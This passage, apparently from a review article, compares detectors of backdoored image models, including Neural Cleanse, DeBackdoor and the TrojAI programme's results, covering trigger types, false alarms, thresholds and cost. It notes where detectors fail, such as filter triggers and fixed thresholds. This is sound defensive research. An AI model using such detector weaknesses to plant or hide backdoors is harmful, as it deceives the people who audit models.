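Neural Cleanse detected overlays almost as often as patches, although an overlay covers the whole image. It did much worse on filters, which also cover the whole image but change each image differently. This suggests that assuming a static trigger limits Neural Cleanse more than assuming a small one. Most of the comparison figures come from an earlier paper, so the two detectors being compared may not have been tested under identical conditions.

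For backdoors that affect only one class of picture, Neural Cleanse found 0% to 23% of the patches, and DeBackdoor found 88% to 100%. These results support the view that the filter backdoors in *FaceHack* were a poor test of trigger size.

DeBackdoor also perfectly separated clean models from models with warped triggers or faint noise that a network computes for each image. It searched only for a fixed pattern when testing for the noise. Popovic and colleagues explain that a model trained on changing triggers also learns some fixed ones as a by-product. A search for static patterns can therefore detect some backdoors that use dynamic triggers.

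### Results from the TrojAI programme

The largest tests come from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started in 2020. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the organizers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and several teams competed to identify those. The early image triggers were coloured polygons placed in the scene. Later rounds added photo filters, such as a sepia tone, partly because many detectors relied on the trigger being localized.

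Researchers initially considered the filters harder to detect. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes them as a more complicated attack than polygons, because a filter alters the whole picture and its effect varies from picture to picture. Its detector looks for unusual values in the model's weights without using any pictures, and it detected both kinds of trigger in TrojAI models.

The analysis of a round from September 2022 covered 216 models and 96 detectors from six teams. The detectors' accuracy was more than 20% lower on backdoored models without a filter trigger than on those with one. Reese and colleagues suggest that changing the whole image, as a filter does, hides a backdoor less well than a subtle local change.

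This result is consistent with the failures on face filters, since the teams had 288 example models to learn from and knew that some contained filters. The analysis also included only detectors that had already done well in the round. The result shows that a spread-out trigger isn't hard to detect if the detector's designers have prepared for it.

In an August 2022 round on object detection, by contrast, smaller triggers were easier to find, as the reasoning behind Neural Cleanse predicts. Detectors were right 89.4% of the time when the largest trigger covered less than 6% of the object, and 78.1% of the time when it covered more. However, the organizers did not vary size on its own, and there were far fewer results for small triggers than for large ones.

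In the September 2022 round, accuracy was also lower for models with fewer than 15 classes (76.2%) than for models with more (86.9%). Wenger et al. and Sarkar et al. used ten-class models in their tests, which may have made detection harder regardless of the trigger.

Searching for the trigger remained one of the programme's two main strategies. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the more successful in the competition, especially for larger models. Methods that examine only the weights were faster, but they worked best on small models and when the team had clean and backdoored examples for comparison.

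### What a detector gives up by assuming less

A detector that accepts more kinds of trigger also has more ways to raise a false alarm, as the experiments with DeBackdoor on MNIST show. Some of the planted patches were 10 by 10 pixels, about 13% of the image, so the search had to allow patches of that size. But a patch that large can change which digit the image shows. The search therefore found "triggers" that worked almost every time in clean models too. These were usually in the middle of the image, where the digit is.

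As a result, the chance that the detector rated a model backdoored with a patch as more suspicious than a clean one fell from 1.0 on the other datasets to 0.9. When the detector named the wrong target class, it always chose the digit 8, because other digits are easy to turn into an 8. Even a detector designed to avoid assumptions about the trigger therefore needs some limit on the trigger's size.

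False alarms were also a major problem throughout TrojAI. Models often learned misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, such as linking cows with grass, and a wider search for triggers will find more of these shortcuts.

DeBackdoor also replaces one broad assumption with a list of specific ones. Popovic and colleagues compare the method to antivirus software, which can miss a new threat until someone adds it to its list. For warped triggers, they took the range of grid sizes from the paper that introduced the attack. The perfect score for warps therefore shows that the search works when the defender knows roughly what to look for.

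Choosing a threshold is also difficult. For warps, the backdoored models had an average score of at least 97.8%, above the detector's usual threshold of 95%. For the faint noise triggers, the average was only 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and 93.4% on traffic signs, even for backdoors with a single target label. These scores were still well above those of clean models, so they separated the two groups perfectly. But a user with only one model to check has no clean models to compare it with, and a fixed threshold of 95% would miss many of these backdoors.

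Searching for more types of trigger also takes longer. On a CIFAR-10 model, the four searches for patches, overlays, warps and noise took about 145 seconds per class on one graphics processor, or 24 minutes for ten classes. At that speed, a face recognition model with 1,283 classes would take about two days, although the user could divide the work among several processors. Neural Cleanse needed 5.2 hours for a model with that many classes, on older hardware.

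Detectors that examine only the weights avoid searching for a trigger, but they don't show what the trigger looks like, which is useful for repair. When Wang and colleagues retrained their six backdoored models on correctly labelled pictures stamped with the reconstructed trigger, the attack success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six. Retraining on clean pictures alone left it above 93% in the four models with a standard white square trigger.
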